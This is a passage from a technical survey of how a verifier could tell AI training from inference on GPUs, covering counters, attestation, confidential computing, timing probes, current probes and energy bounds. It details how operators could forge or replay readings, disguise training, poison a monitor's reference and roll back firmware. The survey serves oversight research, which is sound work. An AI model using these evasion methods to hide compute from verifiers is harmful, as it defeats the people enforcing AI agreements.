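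Rahman and Tajdari do not report the correlation, but one of their tests suggests that it may be high. Accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for window lengths from 15 seconds to two minutes. If most errors came from brief random fluctuations, eight times as much data per window should have removed many of them. The nearly constant accuracy suggests that the classifier keeps mislabeling some workloads. This evidence is indirect because changing the window length also changes what the features measure and the number of examples.

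Pooling results across GPUs has the same problem. A large inference service may run the same program on thousands of GPUs, so a classifier that mistakes the program for training on one GPU will probably make the same mistake on most of them. A verifier who treated each GPU's result as independent evidence would then become almost certain, wrongly, that the service was training.

Correlation can make the investigation easier, though. If the 306 flagged GPUs were all running three services, the verifier would have only three programs to examine. Once an inspector had confirmed that a service was doing inference, the verifier could add that service's readings to the classifier's training data. But a cheater could imitate the readings of an approved service, so the verifier would have to keep checking that the same program was still running.

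The number of false alarms also depends on how the verifier combines the windows. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that combines successive windows of a GPU's supply current. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, whereas flagging 3.06% of individual windows would produce about 32 in the same time. Even at one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, a data center with 10,000 GPUs would have about 27,000 a day.

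### WAVE's slower check of inference claims

Once a verifier has narrowed the alarms to a few programs, more detailed counters could help determine what each one is running. WAVE, a system that Xu and colleagues presented in 2026, uses counters from Nsight Compute to check claims about a model's size during inference.

The paper appears under two titles. Its code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, uses *Wave: Leveraging Architecture Observation for Privacy-Preserving Model Oversight*. Rahman and Tajdari list it as *WAVE: Workload-aware verification via performance-counter evidence for GPU inference*. The repository's version is more likely to be correct because it comes with the paper's own code and data.

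WAVE depends on a regular relationship between a model's dimensions and the work its kernels do. A model with wider layers needs larger matrix multiplications, which take more arithmetic and read more weights from memory. The counters record both for each kernel. The repository includes measurements of the arithmetic in matrix multiplications and of the bytes loaded by the kernels that prepare each token's data for attention. According to Rahman and Tajdari, WAVE uses 24 counters in all.

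The software then looks for a model that would violate the operator's claim but still fit the readings. Suppose a cloud company says it is serving a model with at least 10 billion parameters. The claim passes only if no smaller model could have produced the same readings. A customer could use this check to find out whether a company was charging for a large model while running a smaller one.

The repository describes tests on the H100 and two consumer GPUs, using several configurations of the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen language models. Each run generated two tokens, one from prefill and one from decode, and the software used the decode step for the check. The researchers tested a true claim, by setting the claimed minimum 25% below the model's real size, and a false claim, by setting it 25% above. A false positive is an accusation against an honest operator, and a false negative is a missed false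 claim.

WAVE can also check a claim that a model is no larger than a certain size, which is closer to what a regulator would need. In this case, a cheater tries to make a large model look smaller by restructuring its matrix multiplications. The repository provides 14 test cases, 13 of them with this disguise, all based on layers only 1,024 numbers wide. The layers of a large modern model are many times wider, so the tests provide little evidence of whether the check would work at that scale.

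Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE is 87% to 93% accurate and adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. At that overhead, a job that normally takes one minute would take 13 to 54 minutes. WAVE's accuracy is not comparable with their own 98.2% accuracy, because WAVE is not designed to distinguish training from inference.

That overhead rules out continuous monitoring, but an occasional check of a few seconds of work might be acceptable. WAVE could give a verifier an independent check on the model's size, one of the two figures needed to interpret energy use. The verifier would still need the other figure, the token count, and would have to confirm that the profiled program was the same one that ran during the rest of the day.

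## Which readings survive control of drivers and firmware

The laboratory's accuracy figures assume that the verifier receives true readings. A cheater can disguise a workload so that its true readings look innocent, as in those tests, or leave the workload unchanged and report false readings. A disguise usually slows training, but where false readings work, the GPU can train at full speed. The classifier may then correctly label the workload that the false readings describe and still miss the training.

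The chip's own readings are good evidence when a tenant controls only the programs on the GPU, but poor evidence when the person being checked runs the driver, even with a better classifier. Power is a partial exception because a verifier can also measure it from outside the chip.

### Each reading against each level of cheater

The table shows whether a verifier can trust each reading. The word in parentheses gives the basis for each answer. "Vendor" means NVIDIA's documents, "researchers" means a statement in a research paper, and "inference" means reasoning from the path the reading takes. The last column covers NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which switches some readings off.

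| Reading | Tenant | Operator who controls the drivers | Operator who controls the firmware or tampers with the chip | Full confidential-computing mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and memory utilization | Yes (inference) | No (inference) | No (inference) | Unclear |
| Tensor activity | Yes (inference) | No (researchers) | No (inference) | Off (vendor) |
| DRAM activity | Yes (inference) | No (researchers) | No (inference) | Off (vendor) |
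| Bytes read and written | Yes, during profiling sessions (inference) | No (researchers) | No (inference) | Off (vendor) |
| Memory used | Yes (inference) | No (inference) | No (inference) | Unclear |
| Power | Yes (inference) | Only if an outside meter agrees (inference) | Only if an outside meter agrees (inference) | Unclear |
| PCIe and NVLink traffic | Yes (inference) | No (researchers), unless another party counts the same traffic | No (inference), with the same exception | Probably off (inference) |

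None of the table's entries is based on a demonstration. The "researchers" entries come from Monfared and colleagues, who state that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the device, but their experiments test timing probes rather than this claim. The claim is plausible, but an experiment on a current data-center GPU would show which counters it applies to and whether forgery leaves any trace.

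### A tenant with an ordinary account

NVIDIA closed the performance counters to ordinary users after researchers showed in 2018 that a program could use them to spy on other work on the same GPU. NVIDIA's help page for the resulting error, *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, explains that an administrator can restore access. The restriction applies to reading the counters rather than changing them, but a program that cannot read a counter is unlikely to be able to alter it.

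The cloud provider runs the driver and the monitoring program, so the tenant also cannot change the other readings before the provider receives them. The provider would have separate figures for reads and writes only during short profiling sessions.

A tenant who runs the driver inside a virtual machine can falsify any reading that passes through the driver, as an operator can. The provider would then have to rely on its own power meters and network records.

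### Resetting, suppressing and forging

A reset erases part of the history. For example, a routine driver upgrade returns the energy total to zero. The verifier would see the total fall and could ask for an explanation.

Suppressing readings leaves a gap, like the blank values DCGM publishes while paused for a profiler. Since developers have good reasons to run profilers, an operator could explain many such gaps. A verifier might limit how many hours of gaps it will accept.

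Forgery is more serious because a forged record can look complete. In a mild example, NVIDIA's *Error Injection* describes a DCGM feature that lets administrators simulate GPU faults to check that their alarms work. After an injection, DCGM reports an error that the GPU never had.

DCGM's injection feature is a legitimate testing tool, and NVIDIA describes it in terms of faults rather than activity. According to NVIDIA's field catalog, DCGM's test command accepts "injectable" fields, but this does not establish that tensor activity is one of them. Still, the feature means that a value in DCGM's output may not have come from the hardware. A dishonest operator wouldn't need the feature, because NVIDIA publishes DCGM's source code and the operator could run a modified version.

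Readings about security have the same weakness. DCGM has a field that shows whether confidential computing is on, but a verifier who relied on it would have to trust the software that reports it, and confidential computing is supposed to remove the need for that trust.

The readings in an invented record have to be consistent with each other. If the record shows idle matrix units on a hot chip drawing 650 watts, someone will ask what the chip was doing. An operator can avoid this problem with a replay, by saving genuine readings from permitted work and submitting them again while the GPU does something else.

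A verifier could test the software by asking the operator to run a known workload at an unannounced time. NVIDIA supplies a load generator for checking DCGM's measurements, which could provide that workload. A correct result would show that the readings were genuine during the test, but the operator could go back to forging them a minute later.

### Memory, links and power

The driver and firmware allocate memory to programs and report the total as memory used. The figure is not based on an independent count of hardware events, so an operator who controls the driver and firmware can also control the figure.

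Link traffic is harder to forge because the data one GPU sends is also received by another device. If eight GPUs exchange 3.5 GB each per training step, as in the earlier example, altering one GPU's record would create a mismatch with the others, though an operator who owns all eight can alter every record. The comparison is more useful when the traffic reaches equipment that another party controls, such as a cloud provider's network switches.

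A forged power reading has to stay close to what an outside meter shows. The operator could not pass off a GPU drawing 600 watts as idle, but could pass off training as prefill, because the two may draw similar power. An outside meter can therefore verify the power reading but not the tensor or memory readings.

### A route around the driver

Most data-center servers have a second route to the GPU through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. Technicians use it to manage the server remotely. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), they can normally also use it to get information about attached devices, including temperature and performance counters.

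The BMC could help a provider that rents out whole machines. The customer would control the driver, while the provider kept control of the BMC and compared its readings with those from the customer's software. But the white paper does not specify which counters are available. If a privileged host can also alter counters on the device, as Monfared and colleagues state, the BMC might report the altered values.

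The second route adds little when the operator owns the server, because the operator then controls the BMC too. In confidential-computing mode, NVIDIA limits the BMC to anonymous information about the card's health.

### What signed firmware protects

Secure boot, the GPU's signature check, makes firmware harder to replace than a driver. The check depends on a root of trust, a part of the chip whose correctness everything else relies on. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, this part verifies a key that NVIDIA fused into the GPU. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset.

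The firmware's signature protects the program that gathers readings inside the GPU, but current chips do not sign the readings themselves. If the firmware correctly reports a tensor activity of 0.45, the driver can still change it to 0.05 before any monitoring program receives it, and the firmware's signature will remain valid.

Servers also have secure boot for the host, in which the motherboard checks signatures on the operating system and its drivers. This helps an operator guard against outside attackers, but it is less useful to a verifier who distrusts the operator, because the operator configures the motherboard and can choose which signatures it accepts.

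An operator who gets past the GPU's firmware check can falsify readings at their source. The BMC and an honest driver would then receive the same false number. The operator might get past the check by loading an old firmware version that has a valid signature but a known flaw. NVIDIA lists such rollback attacks among the threats that its confidential-computing mode is meant to resist.

### What an attestation report covers

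To produce an attestation report, the GPU computes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of its firmware and of selected settings that affect security. It has room for 64 hashes. NVIDIA considered it impractical to hash every register and all of memory, so it chose the settings that mattered most. The GPU signs the report with a key unique to that chip.

The recipient compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each firmware and driver release. NVIDIA also runs a service that shows whether it has revoked the chip's certificate. If the hashes match and the certificate has not been revoked, the recipient has good evidence that the GPU is genuine and in an approved state.

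The items in NVIDIA's and Nertney and Mandakolathur's accounts of confidential computing include no activity readings. Tensor activity would not suit comparison with a reference value anyway, because there is no fixed value for how busy a chip should have been. Monfared and colleagues likewise conclude that attestation tools in general can verify where a workload came from and whether it is isolated from others, but do not reveal how it uses the hardware.

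Suppose a GPU passes attestation at 9 a.m., trains a model until noon and passes again. Between the two checks, the driver sends the verifier power and memory readings recorded last week from an inference service. Both attestation reports are accurate because the firmware and settings never changed, but they don't show what the GPU ran that morning.

The report also describes the GPU, not the software on the host. The verifier needs a second attestation, from the host's main processor, to establish that a genuine driver is running. In confidential computing, the driver runs inside a virtual machine. An Intel or AMD processor isolates that virtual machine from the rest of the server and attests to what it contains. NVIDIA's product terms, last modified in September 2026, define its confidential computing as attestation software used together with the data-center driver and CUDA, its programming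 platform (NVIDIA, 2026).

This arrangement could protect some readings, but the verifier would have to approve the whole virtual machine, including the driver and the monitoring program, and the developer would have to run its work inside that machine. The server's administrator could then interrupt the readings but not easily rewrite them. Monfared and colleagues say that confidential mode provides "basic telemetry sealing" but does not guarantee an account of how much of the chip's resources a workload used.

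If only the host has such protection, the verifier gains less. A protected program on the host could record and sign the GPU's readings, but it would also sign any false readings the GPU supplied.

### Confidential computing switches the counters off

NVIDIA designed confidential computing to hide a customer's data and code from the company that operates the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA disables performance counters in full confidential mode because they reveal what a program is doing. Disabling them also withholds the information that a verifier wants from them.

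| Mode | Performance counters | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| CC-Off, the standard mode | Available to administrators | No confidential-computing features are active |
| CC-On, the full mode | Off | Passes if the GPU matches NVIDIA's reference values |
| CC-DevTools, for developers | Available, according to the white paper | Report identifies the mode, and the check fails |
| Protected PCIe, for servers with eight Hopper GPUs | Nsight profiling unsupported | Covers the configuration of the GPUs and the switches between them |

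CC-DevTools mode keeps the encryption but allows access to the counters so that developers can tune their programs. In release notes for its trusted-computing software, NVIDIA (2025) states that attestation will clearly identify a GPU in this mode and fail it. This protects customers from a cloud provider that might put their data on a GPU that leaks information through its counters.

NVIDIA's documents conflict on whether profiling works in CC-DevTools, the developer mode. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues* list for Nsight Compute, profiling does not work in any confidential-computing mode, but the white paper describes profiling as the purpose of CC-DevTools. The list may be out of date, or the problem may affect only Nsight Compute. A verifier who needed separate read and write figures would have to test the exact combination of chip, driver and profiler.

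Under NVIDIA's standard rules, a verifier can have either the profiling counters or a passing attestation, but not both. The GPU still produces an attestation report in CC-DevTools mode, so a verifier might be able to use a different rule that accepts this mode and checks only that the firmware is genuine. But the readings would still pass through the driver, and the customer would lose some protection against spying.

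According to NVIDIA's summary of Protected PCIe mode, attestation measures the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches that link them. A verifier can learn from this which equipment is working together, but not how much data it exchanges. From this alone, the verifier can't determine whether a group of eight linked GPUs is training a large model or serving one.

A program can also run without a successful attestation. In full confidential mode, the driver blocks work until someone marks the GPU as ready. NVIDIA's attestation software normally does this, but according to the release notes, users can do it by hand. This ready setting protects customers from their own mistakes. A verifier would need to get the signed report directly, with proof that the GPU had just produced it, and would need a new one after every reset.

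### Could an attested mode limit training?

A verifier might still learn something about training from an attested configuration if that configuration made training difficult. In NVIDIA's August 2025 software, the ordinary confidential mode gave each virtual machine a single GPU and did not support direct communication between GPUs. Both confidential modes also excluded GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards exchange data directly with GPU memory. Large training runs depend on this kind of fast data exchange.

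Early versions of the H100's confidential mode moved about 4 GB per second between the host and the GPU. At that speed, the 3.5 GB that each GPU sends per step in the earlier example would take about 0.9 seconds, and receiving the same amount could take another 0.9 seconds. The arithmetic in each step takes about a second. If the GPU could not overlap communication with arithmetic, training would run at a third to a half of its normal speed, a slowdown that a determined operator might accept.

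NVIDIA called the restriction to one GPU temporary and has since tested confidential inference on its Blackwell Ultra servers with a model of 397 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone are too large for one of these GPUs, so the test must have used several together.

NVIDIA reports that confidential mode made little difference to speed in those tests. This would make it easier to require the mode for inference services. It would also make the mode less of an obstacle to training if training speed is similarly unaffected, but the tests measured only inference.

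### Attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing has its own history of failures, most of them in the main processors on which the GPU's protection depends. Monfared and colleagues cite four attacks on these processors:

- Foreshadow exploited the internal design of Intel processors to defeat the isolation of SGX, Intel's older system for protected programs.
- CacheOut showed that a further weakness of the same general kind could expose protected data.
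- Plundervolt undermined SGX by causing errors in protected calculations.
- A voltage-based attack on AMD processors undermined SEV, the technology that isolates AMD's confidential virtual machines.

They also cite a practical, low-cost break of NVIDIA's own confidential computing. Vendors have responded to many published attacks with updates or new designs, so an old attack may not work on a current chip. It matters more to a verifier that protected systems can fail after people have begun to rely on them. A treaty would need rules for readings collected between the discovery of a flaw and its repair.

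NVIDIA intends the system to stop basic physical attacks, such as placing a device on the PCIe connection to copy or change the traffic, but it places sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Denial of service is also out of scope. No chip can stop the operator from disconnecting the network or the power, so a verifier would have to handle the missing readings through inspection or penalties.

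These choices make sense for a cloud customer. A provider that attacked its customers' chips with laboratory equipment would risk its business, and many of its staff could see the machines it attacked. Under a treaty, the operator could own the building, employ everyone in it and have years to work on a single chip. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

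Outsiders also struggle to check how strong the protection is. Gu and colleagues call the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) points to the lack of public specifications. NVIDIA signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. Two governments that distrust each other would both have to trust NVIDIA, an American company, or find an independent way to examine its work.

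### NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has tried once before to recognize a workload that its customers wanted to run. In February 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find them. NVIDIA announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. The company sold miners a separate line of processors.

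NVIDIA said that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would authenticate one another to stop users from removing the limit. In March, however, it mistakenly released a test driver that removed the limit on some systems. People downloaded copies before NVIDIA withdrew the driver.

NVIDIA extended the mining limiter to other cards in May 2021. Within months, independent mining programs had recovered roughly 70% of full speed on limited cards. In early 2022, hackers who had stolen data from NVIDIA demanded, among other things, that it remove the limiter. They also leaked certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software, which are different from the keys that protect GPU firmware. By May 2022, about 14 months after the first limited card went on sale, a mining program offered full speed. Ethereum ended mining that September.

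Because the mistaken driver came from NVIDIA, a check on its origin would not have rejected it. A signature shows who approved the software, but not whether it does what a third party needs. Firmware that a vendor had deliberately altered to help an operator cheat would also pass such a check.

In some respects the limiter had an easier task than a training monitor would. Ethereum mining used one fixed algorithm, whereas training uses many model designs, number formats and programs. NVIDIA could also keep its detector narrow and leave other kinds of mining unrestricted. A monitor that recognized only one form of training would be much less useful to a regulator.

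In other respects, the limiter operated under harder conditions. It ran on cards in people's homes, with no inspector or outside meter. Miners could buy a card, experiment for as long as they liked and share whatever worked, with no penalty for failed attempts. An operator under a treaty would have to experiment secretly, and a failed attempt might show up as a failed attestation or an unexplained gap. The cards of 2021 also lacked the attestation checks that came with confidential computing, which NVIDIA first introduced to its GPUs with Hopper.

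The comparison therefore applies best to a scheme where the vendor's software recognizes training by itself and the verifier accepts the result without further checks. Miners defeated that kind of scheme for profit. A state trying to hide a large training run would have more money and expertise, and might also have the vendor's help.

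## Checks that do not rely on the chip's own report

A verifier who suspects that an operator has forged the readings needs evidence that does not pass through the operator's software. Researchers have tried giving the GPU timed tasks, which it can finish quickly only if it has spare capacity, and measuring its electricity supply with instruments that the verifier owns.

### Timing probes

Monfared and colleagues designed their timing probes for a verifier who trusts neither the host nor the GPU. The verifier sends a task containing fresh random numbers, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance. It then checks whether the answer is correct and how long it took to arrive. A correct answer within the time limit suggests that enough of the hardware was free to do the task, while a late answer suggests that something else was using the hardware.

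| Task | What the GPU must do | What it competes for |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try many inputs until one produces a hash below a target | General arithmetic lanes and main memory |
| Sequential delay | Square large numbers many times in a chain, where each step needs the previous result | General arithmetic lanes |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large matrices until one result meets a target | Matrix units |
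| Memory residency | Hash data from a large random block that should be in the GPU's memory | Space in main memory |

Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it. For matrix multiplication, the researchers use Freivalds' algorithm. If the GPU returns *C* as the product of *A* and *B*, the verifier picks a random vector *r* and checks whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. In the standard version, a wrong answer has at most a 1-in-2 chance of passing each round, and so at most a 1-in-32 chance of passing five. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, like those in the tests, five rounds take less than 1/2,000 of the arithmetic needed for the multiplication itself.

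Proof-of-work times depend on luck, so a single answer time is weak evidence of a slowdown. The times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The verifier would need to average about 225 answers to detect a 20% slowdown at three standard errors. Sequential-delay times vary much less.

The probes ran on GPUs that were also running language models. On a T4, a small data-center GPU, a model with 7 billion parameters delayed the proof-of-work answers more than a model with 1.1 billion did. The matrix probe showed the same pattern on an H100.

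The memory test gave the clearest result. The researchers put a 60 GB block of random data in an H100's 80 GB memory and sent challenges at random times. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the host's memory. A model with 72 billion parameters did not fit beside the block, so part of the block moved to the host's memory and the answers slowed noticeably.

Running the three computing probes continuously raised power draw and noticeably slowed the language models. The memory test had almost no effect on power draw or speed, but it left only 20 GB free. That is too little to serve many useful models or to train the 1-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which needs at least 24 GB unless the developer keeps some data in the host's memory. The test therefore suits GPUs that the operator has declared idle or lightly used.

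### Why the probes do not identify training

Any demanding program can delay a probe's answer. Prefill and training both keep the matrix units busy, so either would probably slow the matrix probe. Monfared and colleagues tested the probes against models that were generating text, not training, and did not measure false-positive or false-negative rates.

The probes are therefore best for checking claims about spare capacity. If the operator declares a GPU idle and its answers arrive late, the verifier has good reason to investigate. But if the operator declares a busy inference service, the verifier should expect slow answers, and replacing some of the inference with training might not change the response times much.

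A quick answer might also come from the wrong GPU. The researchers propose a fingerprint based on small rounding differences between GPU models, which could distinguish an H100 from an A100 but not one H100 from another. They accept this weakness, but it is more serious for a treaty because an undeclared H100 could respond in place of a declared one, so the verifier would again need a complete list of accelerators.

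### Measuring the supply current

An outside instrument can measure changes in the GPU's current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, placed a Rogowski probe around the auxiliary power cables of one H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory. The probe is a coil that responds to the magnetic field of a changing current. They recorded about 10 million samples a second for five seconds at a time.

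The researchers made 930 recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. A random forest distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

All the inference recordings were of prefill-style forward passes, the hardest kind of inference to tell from training, and used the same batch sizes as the training runs. They contain no decode, so they don't show how the classifier would perform on a normal language-model service.

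The optimizer update was the most recognizable part of training. Memory bandwidth limits the update, and the current drops briefly because much of the chip is idle until data arrives. The update lasted 10 milliseconds in the earlier H100 example, and the probe would take about 100,000 samples in that time.

A slower and cheaper instrument might be enough, since accuracy fell only to about 95% when the researchers kept one sample in 256, or about 38,000 a second. Recording length could matter more than sampling rate. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, but a run with steps longer than five seconds would produce some recordings without one.

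### Disguises against the current probe

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of disguised training, using the same 17 models and four types of disguise. The detection ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals. The researchers measured the slowdown on four of the models, in training tokens per second compared with ordinary full fine-tuning.

| Disguise | Detected without training on any disguise | Detected as a held-out strategy | Loss of training speed |
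|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28% to 56% |
| Throttling | 74% to 92% | 100% | 39% to 42% |
| Diluting training with inference | 80% to 100% | 99% to 100% | 48% to 56% |
| Diluting LoRA with inference | 30% to 74% | 48% to 88% | 34% to 69% |

Diluted LoRA was the hardest to detect, as it was for the NVML classifier. The optimizer update took up only about 1% of each recording, and the classifier's features describe the recording as a whole. The researchers therefore added a rule that checks for a single deep drop in current with mostly low-frequency content, which raised detection of diluted LoRA to 98–100%.

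Those figures are weaker evidence than a held-out test would give, because the researchers designed the rule with this disguise in mind and tuned it to add no false alarms on their own undisguised recordings. When they tuned it on some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, it added some false alarms.

All four disguises slowed training considerably. A 28% loss of speed makes training take about 1.4 times as long, and a 69% loss over three times as long. LoRA is usually faster than full fine-tuning, so the slowdowns with LoRA came from the added inference.

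A later test suggests that such classifiers may not transfer well to other recordings. Kimpson ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on recordings of the current drawn by an H200 running a much smaller model, with 168 million parameters. The classifier trained on disguised work flagged every prefill window as training. The one trained only on undisguised work flagged 2.4% of prefill windows, but it completely missed one run in which training shared the GPU with inference.

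### Checking for the declared work

Another approach checks whether the GPU is doing the work its operator declared, rather than whether it is training. Scher and Thiergart described it in a 2024 report on verifying international AI agreements, and Kimpson put it into practice. The verifier first records the electrical current while the operator's own GPU runs the declared work. A detector learns this pattern and raises an alarm when the current departs from it. The detector needs no examples of training or of ways to disguise it.

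The detector learns normal behavior from one part of the reference recordings and sets its alarm threshold from the other, at the level that 5% of the declared windows exceed. To reduce false alarms, the monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

Kimpson tested this on 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200, with decode, prefill and idling as the declared work. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes.

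The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for about 8.35 of those hours, so the result is weak evidence about busy GPUs. The monitor raised no alarms in the remaining 28 minutes, which were all decode with no prefill, but that is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about six an hour.

An alarm means only that the work was undeclared; it may not have been training. The monitor was in alarm almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged runs that calculated weight updates but discarded them, and so trained no model. If an agreement requires operators to declare all their work, these alarms are justified, but an inspector would still have to find out what had run.

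### When the reference recording is wrong

The operator controls the GPU while the verifier records the reference, so the reference is an obvious target for the operator. A verifier would notice some errors at once. When Kimpson left idling out of both parts of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

Other errors give no warning. The threshold is the level that 5% of the second part exceeds, so adding a little training to that part can raise the threshold to the level of training. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training (90 seconds) to 340 windows of declared work, detection of one hidden training run fell to zero, and the monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work.

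A verifier can test the monitor by running known training and checking that it raises an alarm. In one silent failure, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training windows, while a working monitor flagged all of them. But this test would not have exposed the 90-second contamination, because the monitor still flagged over 99% of undisguised training. The test training needs to resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might.

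Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days. References taken from about four minutes of decode on a single day wrongly flagged an average of 29% of decode from other days.

The study did not test diluted LoRA, which was the hardest disguise for the other detectors to catch, or an operator who adapted to the monitor. It also did not test an operator with many models to declare, who would need a much larger reference.

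### One meter for a whole facility

Putting a fast probe on every GPU would be a large undertaking in a data center with 10,000 of them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) instead consider a single meter on the facility's supply. The power swings of a large training run repeat regularly, about once a second. This rate drifts when GPUs slow down or overheat, so they track it with a method from sonar.

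In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needed only two readings a second. The most effective disguise, which greatly varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

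These results are promising, but the researchers had no measurements from a real facility. The method also detects any non-training workload with a similar rhythm.

Power smoothing is another difficulty, because a rack power supply like the one proposed in *EasyRider* would probably remove a once-a-second rhythm in power draw before it reached the facility's meter. The verifier would then need meters between the smoothing equipment and the GPUs.

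### How much computation could a power reading hide?

The same three researchers also examined whether a meter can limit the total amount of undeclared computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), they start from a simple equation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead includes idle power and cooling. Over a period of time, the total energy *E* is:

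*E* = *r*<sub>d</sub>*C*<sub>d</sub> + *r*<sub>h</sub>*C*<sub>h</sub> + *E*<sub>0</sub>

Here *C*<sub>d</sub> and *C*<sub>h</sub> are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, *r*<sub>d</sub> and *r*<sub>h</sub> are the average energy per operation of each kind, and *E*<sub>0</sub> is the overhead. The verifier knows *E* from the meter and *C*<sub>d</sub> from the declaration, but not the other values.

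Energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. An honest operator might use the most expensive plausible operations, so the verifier has to accept a reading that high. A cheater can do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy saved on hidden work. The most hidden work that this allows is:

*C*<sub>h</sub> ≤ [(highest *r*<sub>d</sub> − lowest *r*<sub>d</sub>) × *C*<sub>d</sub> + (highest *E*<sub>0</sub> − lowest *E*<sub>0</sub>)] / lowest *r*<sub>h</sub>

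The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. If the declared work uses a share *h* of the GPU's capacity, at most 1 − *h* is left. The limit on hidden work is the lower of the energy and time limits.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100s. With 16-bit numbers, declared operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). The cheapest hidden operations, with 8-bit integers, used 0.51. The plausible range of overhead was 41.2 watts wide. The A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and twice as many with 8-bit integers. As a share of the chip's 16-bit capacity, the two limits are:

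energy limit = *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 2.14*h* + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − *h*)

More declared work makes it easier to conceal the energy used by hidden work, but leaves less time for that work. The two limits are equal, at 1.16, when *h* is about 0.42. In the worst case, a GPU that is 42% busy with declared work could also do hidden work equal to 1.16 times its full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work uses the faster 8-bit format.

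This worst case assumes that the cheater can reach every favorable extreme at once, which may be impossible, so the researchers also tested real schedules. An honest run used data that made its operations consume a lot of energy. A cheating run did the same number of declared operations on data that required less energy, then added enough hidden 8-bit work to match the honest run's total energy. It hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity while the declared work used about 22%. If a verifier knows only the power reading and the declared work's number format, the most a cheater could hide in these conditions is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

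### What lowers the limit to 0.059

More information about the declared work, or stronger assumptions about the hidden work, lowers the limit. The conditions in each row of the table also apply to the rows below it.

| Added condition | Limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier reruns the declared work to measure its energy use, and knows the operator's clock speed and where the data was stored | 0.34 |
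| Hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two tested language-model workloads | 0.071 |
| The GPU's overhead is that of a chip with a program loaded, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The second condition is hard to meet. Clock speed affects voltage and therefore energy per operation. Without knowing the operator's clock speed, the verifier gains little from rerunning the work, and the limit stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues note that no deployable method exists for observing this speed. They suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect it, but did not test this.

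The third condition makes the biggest proportional difference. The worst case assumes hidden operations that multiply zeros, which use the least energy but achieve nothing, so excluding them is reasonable. But the researchers measured only two useful workloads, and others might use less energy per operation. A simpler assumption is that the hidden work uses 16-bit arithmetic, as most large training runs do. On its own, this assumption lowers the limit from 1.16 to 0.66.

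All these figures depend on the A100's built-in energy counter. An outside meter would also record power supply losses and the power used for cooling, which would make the overhead less certain. The researchers could not control the clock speed, so an operator with that control might exceed the 1.16.

The researchers' calculation covers only one GPU. If the same limit, a share of 0.059, applied to 10,000 A100s, the hidden work could still reach 10²⁴ operations in about 63 days.

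### Recognizing training and limiting computation

The classifier's 97% accuracy and the worst-case limit of 1.16 are compatible because they are based on different aspects of power use. The classifier uses the pattern of electrical current over time. It has no measure of total energy, because Gargiulo and Kulp's probe does not respond to steady current and their features ignore the overall size of the signal. The calculation of hidden work uses only total energy.

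A verifier may therefore know that a GPU is training but not how much, or know roughly how much it computed but not what kind of work it did. Using both kinds of evidence would make cheating harder, though nobody has tested the combination. The cheating schedule that hid 0.41 of capacity passed the energy test, but a detector like Kimpson's might have shown that the current no longer matched the declared work.

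Measuring total energy use can also reveal extra computation that the pattern of electrical current does not. An operator who declares ten hours of inference and runs twenty may produce the expected current pattern throughout, but will use much more energy than expected.

The energy calculation also assumes that the declared work took place. If the operator skipped it, they could use the energy and time set aside for it on something else. The verifier needs separate evidence that the work ran, such as from rerunning a sample and comparing the results.

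### Comparing reported power with measured power

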